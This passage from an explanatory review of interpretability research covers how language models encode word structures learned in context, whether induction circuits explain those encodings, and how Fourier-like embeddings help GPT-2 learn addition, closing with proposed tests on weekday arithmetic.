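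The researchers averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each word over the most recent part of the list and plotted the averages along their first two principal components. When the list was long enough, the 16 points formed the grid. The words had no such arrangement in the training text, so the model must have taken it from the prompt.

To measure this, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

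E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low energy means that neighbours have similar activations. Since shrinking all the activations would also lower it, a fairer version divides by the same sum over all pairs of words. Suppose four words form a line and their activations lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on some axis. The squared distances add up to 3 for the three neighbouring pairs and to 20 for all six pairs, so the normalised energy is 0.15. If the same words lie at 1, 3, 0 and 2 instead, the neighbouring pairs add up to 17 and the energy is 0.85.

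The energy reached its minimum shortly before the predictions began to improve rapidly. This also happened in Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, which have about 1 and 2 billion parameters. So for part of the prompt, the activations of each small model already follow the structure while its predictions are still poor.

Park and colleagues also linked the seven weekdays in a ring in shuffled order. The first two principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations still showed the usual order of the week, and the shuffled ring appeared only in the third and fourth. With enough examples, the model's predictions nevertheless followed the shuffled order. The most prominent circle in a model's activations can therefore differ from the one that matches its answers.

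### Whether the grid does any work

Park and colleagues concluded that reorganising its activations allows the model to do the task. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation that needs no map. An induction circuit consists of two types of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each word to the next position. Induction heads then find earlier occurrences of the current word and raise the score of whatever followed it. If "bird" once followed "apple", the model can predict "bird" after the next "apple", which is always a valid step in a random walk.

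The previous-token heads could also produce the grid as a by-product. They mix each word's vector with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Averaged over a long walk, the vector for word i becomes roughly

eᵢ + (the average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i).

Arditi applied this formula once to 16 random vectors, and their first two principal components showed a clear grid.

For a ring of seven words, we can work out the effect exactly. If the original vectors are perpendicular and equally long, their variation divides equally among three planes, which correspond to waves with one, two and three cycles around the ring. Mixing multiplies the variation in the plane with k cycles by

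(1 + cos(2πk/7))²,

which is 2.64, 0.60 and 0.01 for k = 1, 2 and 3. The plane with one cycle, in which the words lie in order on a plain circle, now holds 81 per cent of the variation. A single averaging step is enough to make a clean circle out of nothing.

Arditi tested the explanation on Llama-3.1-8B by switching off attention heads.

| Heads switched off | Probability given to valid words | Grid in the activations |
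|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| The 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | Still present |
| The 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

Switching off 32 other heads lowered the figure only to about 0.85. In the middle row, the model still encodes the grid cleanly, but the intervention deliberately removed most of what it needs to name a neighbour.

Arditi acknowledges that the explanation is incomplete. Real heads transform what they copy, and they start copying at the first word, but the grid appears only after many words.

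Other interventions suggest that the model uses at least some of the encoding. Park and colleagues replaced the first two principal components of the current word's activation with those of another word. On the grid, Llama's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent without the change. Replacing three components raised the figure to 68 per cent. But the change may only cause later layers to process the current word as the other word, and the induction heads could then look up that word's successors. *Arithmetic in the Wild* likewise found that Llama uses a circle of months to identify the starting month and does the addition elsewhere.

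Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the three directions that best captured the grid. The probability of valid words fell from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while removing three random directions had no effect. Switching off 32 of the heads that copy the previous word lowered it to 28 per cent, and also removing the three grid directions lowered it to 20 per cent, close to the 18.8 per cent expected from guessing. So the directions matter, but most of the ability also depends on the copying heads. The experiment used only one arrangement of words, and it can't separate the effect of the grid's shape from that of the words' identity because the same directions carry both.

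Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama infers the overall structure in addition to copying. They compared walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same words. Adding the average difference in activations between the two types of walk to the activations for a ring walk moved the predictions 45 per cent of the way towards the grid. This shows that the model uses something that distinguishes the two types.

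Their other evidence is weaker. When they patched in activations from a grid walk, the model favoured grid links that the ring walk had never shown. But the grid walk would have shown those links, so the patched activations could just contain successors copied from it. The ring's energy also rose slightly with a longer prompt, from 0.785 to 0.828, although the researchers describe the geometry as improving along with the predictions.

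### When the answer comes a few tokens later

Lepori and colleagues asked whether a model can still use such a structure once the walk has ended. They tested the instruction-trained versions of Gemma-3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 (13 billion). The words formed 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grids, or lines of 16 or 25 words. For the lines, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

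They also measured the distance correlation. For every pair of words, they took the distance between the two activations and the number of steps between the words on the grid, then correlated the two lists. Opposite corners of a 4-by-4 grid are six steps apart, so their activations should be much further apart than those of neighbours. The normalised energy measures only whether neighbours are close together, while the distance correlation also depends on the overall layout.

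By both measures, the activations generally came to match the structure as the prompt grew, though less regularly in some cases, such as Gemma-3 4B on the 5-by-5 grid. For each model and structure, Lepori and colleagues chose the prompt length with the highest distance correlation and tested next-word prediction in two formats. In the prefilled format, the walk is the start of the model's reply, and the model continues it. In the instruction format, the walk is part of the user's message, and the model must give the next word in its reply, after a few formatting tokens and an answer marker.

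Over 1,000 assignments of words to positions, the models reliably named a valid neighbour in the prefilled format but struggled in the instruction format. The encoding doesn't explain this gap, because both measures of it were almost the same in the two formats, and any small difference favoured the instruction format. Extending the prompts to 1,500 tokens did not help.

An induction circuit would produce this pattern. In the prefilled format, the current token is the last word of the walk, so the induction heads can match it to its earlier occurrences. In the instruction format, the current token is an answer marker that never occurred in the walk, so the model would first have to retrieve the last word and then find its neighbours. Lepori and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, the delay adds a step to the computation without changing the encoding.

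### The rule "two steps down"

In a second task, Lepori and colleagues tested whether the model could use the map for more than naming neighbours. After the walk, they added pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "the second word is two steps below the first". The model had to infer the rule and apply it to a new first word. They also tested a one-step rule and, for the 5-by-5 grid, a rule that went two steps down and one across. Most prompts contained ten example pairs, and the whole text was in the prefilled format.

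All four models did poorly on most versions. The best results were about 40 per cent, on the 4-by-4 grid with the one-step and two-step rules. For the one-step rule, a model can guess by picking any word that appeared next to the given word in the walk, without having learned the rule.

| Structure | Accuracy of guessing a neighbour, one-step rule (%) |
|---|---|
| Line of 16 | 53.3 |
| Line of 25 | 52.1 |
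| 4-by-4 grid | 33.3 |
| 5-by-5 grid | 31.2 |

So 40 per cent on the 4-by-4 grid is only slightly better than guessing a neighbour.

The two-step rule also makes the answer easier to guess on this grid, which Lepori and colleagues don't mention. The rule links the top two rows to the bottom two, so its eight possible pairs use each of the 16 words exactly once. The prompt gives six pairs as examples. If they are all different, they use 12 words and the question uses a thirteenth, which leaves three possible answers. A model that picked a word it hadn't yet seen in a pair would be right a third of the time, without using the grid. On the 5-by-5 grid, avoiding words that were already answers leaves about 14 candidates, so a guess would be right only about 7 per cent of the time. We don't know whether the models guess in this way, but because they could, 40 per cent is weak evidence that they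 use the grid.

To test whether the rule itself was the problem, Lepori and colleagues wrote out each word's coordinates in the prompt. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models exceeded 75 per cent on the 4-by-4 grid with the one-step and two-step rules. The models can therefore infer such rules from examples. But they can solve this version by changing a written number, such as the row number from 0 to 2, without moving between locations in activation space, which may be the operation they lack.

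Lepori and colleagues contrast inert encodings with "deployable" ones, which play a causal role in the model's response to a given context. A "flexibly deployable" encoding also works in contexts other than the one that produced it. They conclude that the encodings learned from these prompts are largely inert in the new tasks. This is plausible, but they did not change the activations to test it. A model could instead be using the grid in a computation that goes wrong.

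They do show that the activations for the same words matched the grid less well in the example pairs than in the walk. They take this as further evidence that the models don't use the grid to learn the rule. On Arditi's account, however, the match would weaken in any case, because a word in a "two steps down" pair no longer follows one of its neighbours on the grid.

The layer where the encoding forms could also matter. Park and colleagues found a clear grid in layer 26 of Llama's 32 layers. Information from one layer of an earlier token can reach a later token only in subsequent layers, so a structure that forms this late leaves few layers for further computation. Lepori and colleagues suggest that making the structure available to earlier layers, through training or intervention, might help.

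Models do seem to use some in-context encodings. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a subspace that keeps its structure across contexts and causally contributes to the model's inferences. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) compares sessions in which models did or did not infer a hidden context. When they did, probes could read the context more easily, and its encoding was more consistent across stimuli. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some failures occur because the encoding is less orderly, rather than because the model doesn't use it.

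### Models that write out their reasoning

Lepori and colleagues also gave the rule task to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These are large commercial models from 2025, and outsiders can't examine their activations. Several did much better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the prompt stated the coordinates, so the rule was not the difficulty. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often but not always recognised the grid, even though any description that mentioned a grid of the right size counted as correct. Telling the models the size of the grid improved their accuracy on the rule task but did not make it perfect.

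Written reasoning did not consistently help. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its accuracy, but turning off reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes raised accuracy considerably, especially in predicting the next word on lines. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then relied on its activations instead of a faulty written account.

### Training GPT-2 to add numbers

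In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models on questions such as "What is the sum of 15 and 93?". Both numbers were at most 260, so every number and every sum was a single token. They phrased the question in five ways and used 27,400 problems for training and 3,420 for testing.

| Model | Weights before this training | Passes through the training problems | Test accuracy (%) |
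|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | Pretrained | 50 | 99.74 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | Random | 500 | 94.44 |
| GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | Random | 700 | 53.95 |
| GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | Random, except for pretrained token embeddings | 700 | 100 |

The experiments in the last two rows separate an encoding from the computation that uses it. In the last row, Zhou and colleagues took the embedding table from the published GPT-2, froze it, and gave all the other layers random weights. The model began with an orderly encoding of numbers but could not add them. It learned the task perfectly with all five random seeds, and much faster than the model without the pretrained table.

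As with the weekdays, random embeddings would have been enough to tell the numbers apart, so the difference between 54 and 100 per cent comes from how the pretrained table arranges the numbers or from another of its properties, such as the typical length of its vectors. With the table, the small model did better than a randomly initialised model 12 times its size.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the benefit to the periodic patterns in the embeddings. In the trained GPT-2 XL, the score for each possible answer is roughly a sum of waves across the numbers. For 15 + 93, waves with long periods raise the scores of numbers near 108. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 raise the scores of even numbers, numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and numbers that end in 8, respectively. The correct answer, 108, is the only number in all four groups.

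They tested this by removing some of the waves from the outputs of the attention layers and MLPs. Accuracy fell to 27.1 per cent without the short periods and to 5.9 per cent without the long periods. As expected, removing only the long periods from the MLPs gave answers wrong by multiples of 10, while removing only the short periods from attention gave answers wrong by less than 6. GPT-2 XL trained from random weights developed no such short-period waves. It had learned roughly how large the sum should be, and its answers were always within 2 of the right one, but it could not always compute the exact number.

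This result is good evidence that a clean encoding can make a computation easier to learn. However, the pretrained embeddings also reflect the size of the numbers and other facts about them, so the periodic patterns may not be solely responsible. GPT-2 also normally uses the same embedding table for inputs and outputs, so the transplant probably gave the model an orderly arrangement of the answers as well as the inputs. A useful control would be to assign the pretrained vectors to the wrong numbers, which would keep the same set of vectors but destroy their order.

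In the transplant experiment, GPT-2 small's 12 layers were enough to find two numbers in a short question and add them exactly. It now seems less likely that GPT-2 has too few layers to add weekdays, although weekday sums would also have to wrap around at seven.

A good encoding doesn't guarantee success at every task. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to multiply, with products of up to 10,000, it answered only 74.6 per cent of new problems correctly, although its scores for possible answers again contained periodic waves. The model made only 25 passes through its training problems, so more training might have helped.

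Some models also need only examples, with no training. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) could not do these additions from the question alone, so the researchers put four solved problems in the prompt. Most of the models' wrong answers were then off by a multiple of 10 (93 per cent for GPT-J and 73 per cent for Phi-2), which suggests that the models usually had the last digit right.

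### What training on weekday sums could show

Nobody seems to have published a fine-tuning test on weekday or month sums. It would be one of the most informative tests to run on GPT-2, which scored at chance on both tasks in experiments by Engels and colleagues.

The test would have to hold back some pairs of a day and a number from training, because a model can memorise 49 answers without learning to add. Months would work better because there are 144 pairs. With 100 pairs for training and 44 for testing, a model that guessed at random would get between three and four test questions right on average.

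If GPT-2 solved the held-back questions after a little training, the most natural explanation would be that it already had a usable encoding and lacked only the computation. If it needed a lot of training, the encoding probably gave it little help. If it learned the training pairs but stayed at chance on the held-back questions, it would have only memorized those pairs. If it failed even on the training pairs under a range of settings, that would be the best evidence that it is unable, in the strongest sense, to do the task.

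We need a comparison to judge whether a model learned a task with only "a little training". Even the successful GPT-2 XL run used about 1.4 million worked examples, counting repeats. One comparison would be to train a second copy of GPT-2 on an invented week, with the same seven names in a different order. If the circle helps, the model should learn the real week from fewer examples than the copy needs for the invented one.

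The invented order should not advance by a fixed number of real days. In the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday, for example, each step is a turn of 102.9 degrees on the real week's circle, so the old encoding would still support addition by rotation. Even with a suitable order, GPT-2 might learn the real week faster only because it can already name the next day.

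The main objection to such tests, raised earlier, is that training may create a new encoding of the days instead of using the existing circle. Results from prompting can't settle whether it does, because a model may learn differently from a prompt. Lee, Sabran and Saxe compared the two ways of learning in medium-sized models and found that learning from the prompt preserves rich representations of the input.

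Freezing part of the model partly answers this objection. The transplant experiment froze the number embeddings, so the model had to use the encoding that GPT-2 had learned from ordinary text. For weekdays, researchers could freeze GPT-2 up to layer 7, where the circle is, and train only the later layers. Those layers could still build another encoding from other information in layer 7. After training, researchers should therefore move the day along the original circle and check whether the answer changes to match, which would show that the new computation uses the original encoding.

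Following a model through its original training would avoid fine-tuning. The Pythia models come with copies saved at many points during training, so one could measure both the weekday circle and the accuracy on weekday sums in each copy. If the circle appeared long before the sums improved, the model would have had the encoding without the ability for part of its training, as the small networks trained on modular addition did before their accuracy jumped. The order alone would not show that the circle helped the model compute the sums. In the grid task, the structure also appears before the predictions improve, but an induction circuit may account for much of both.
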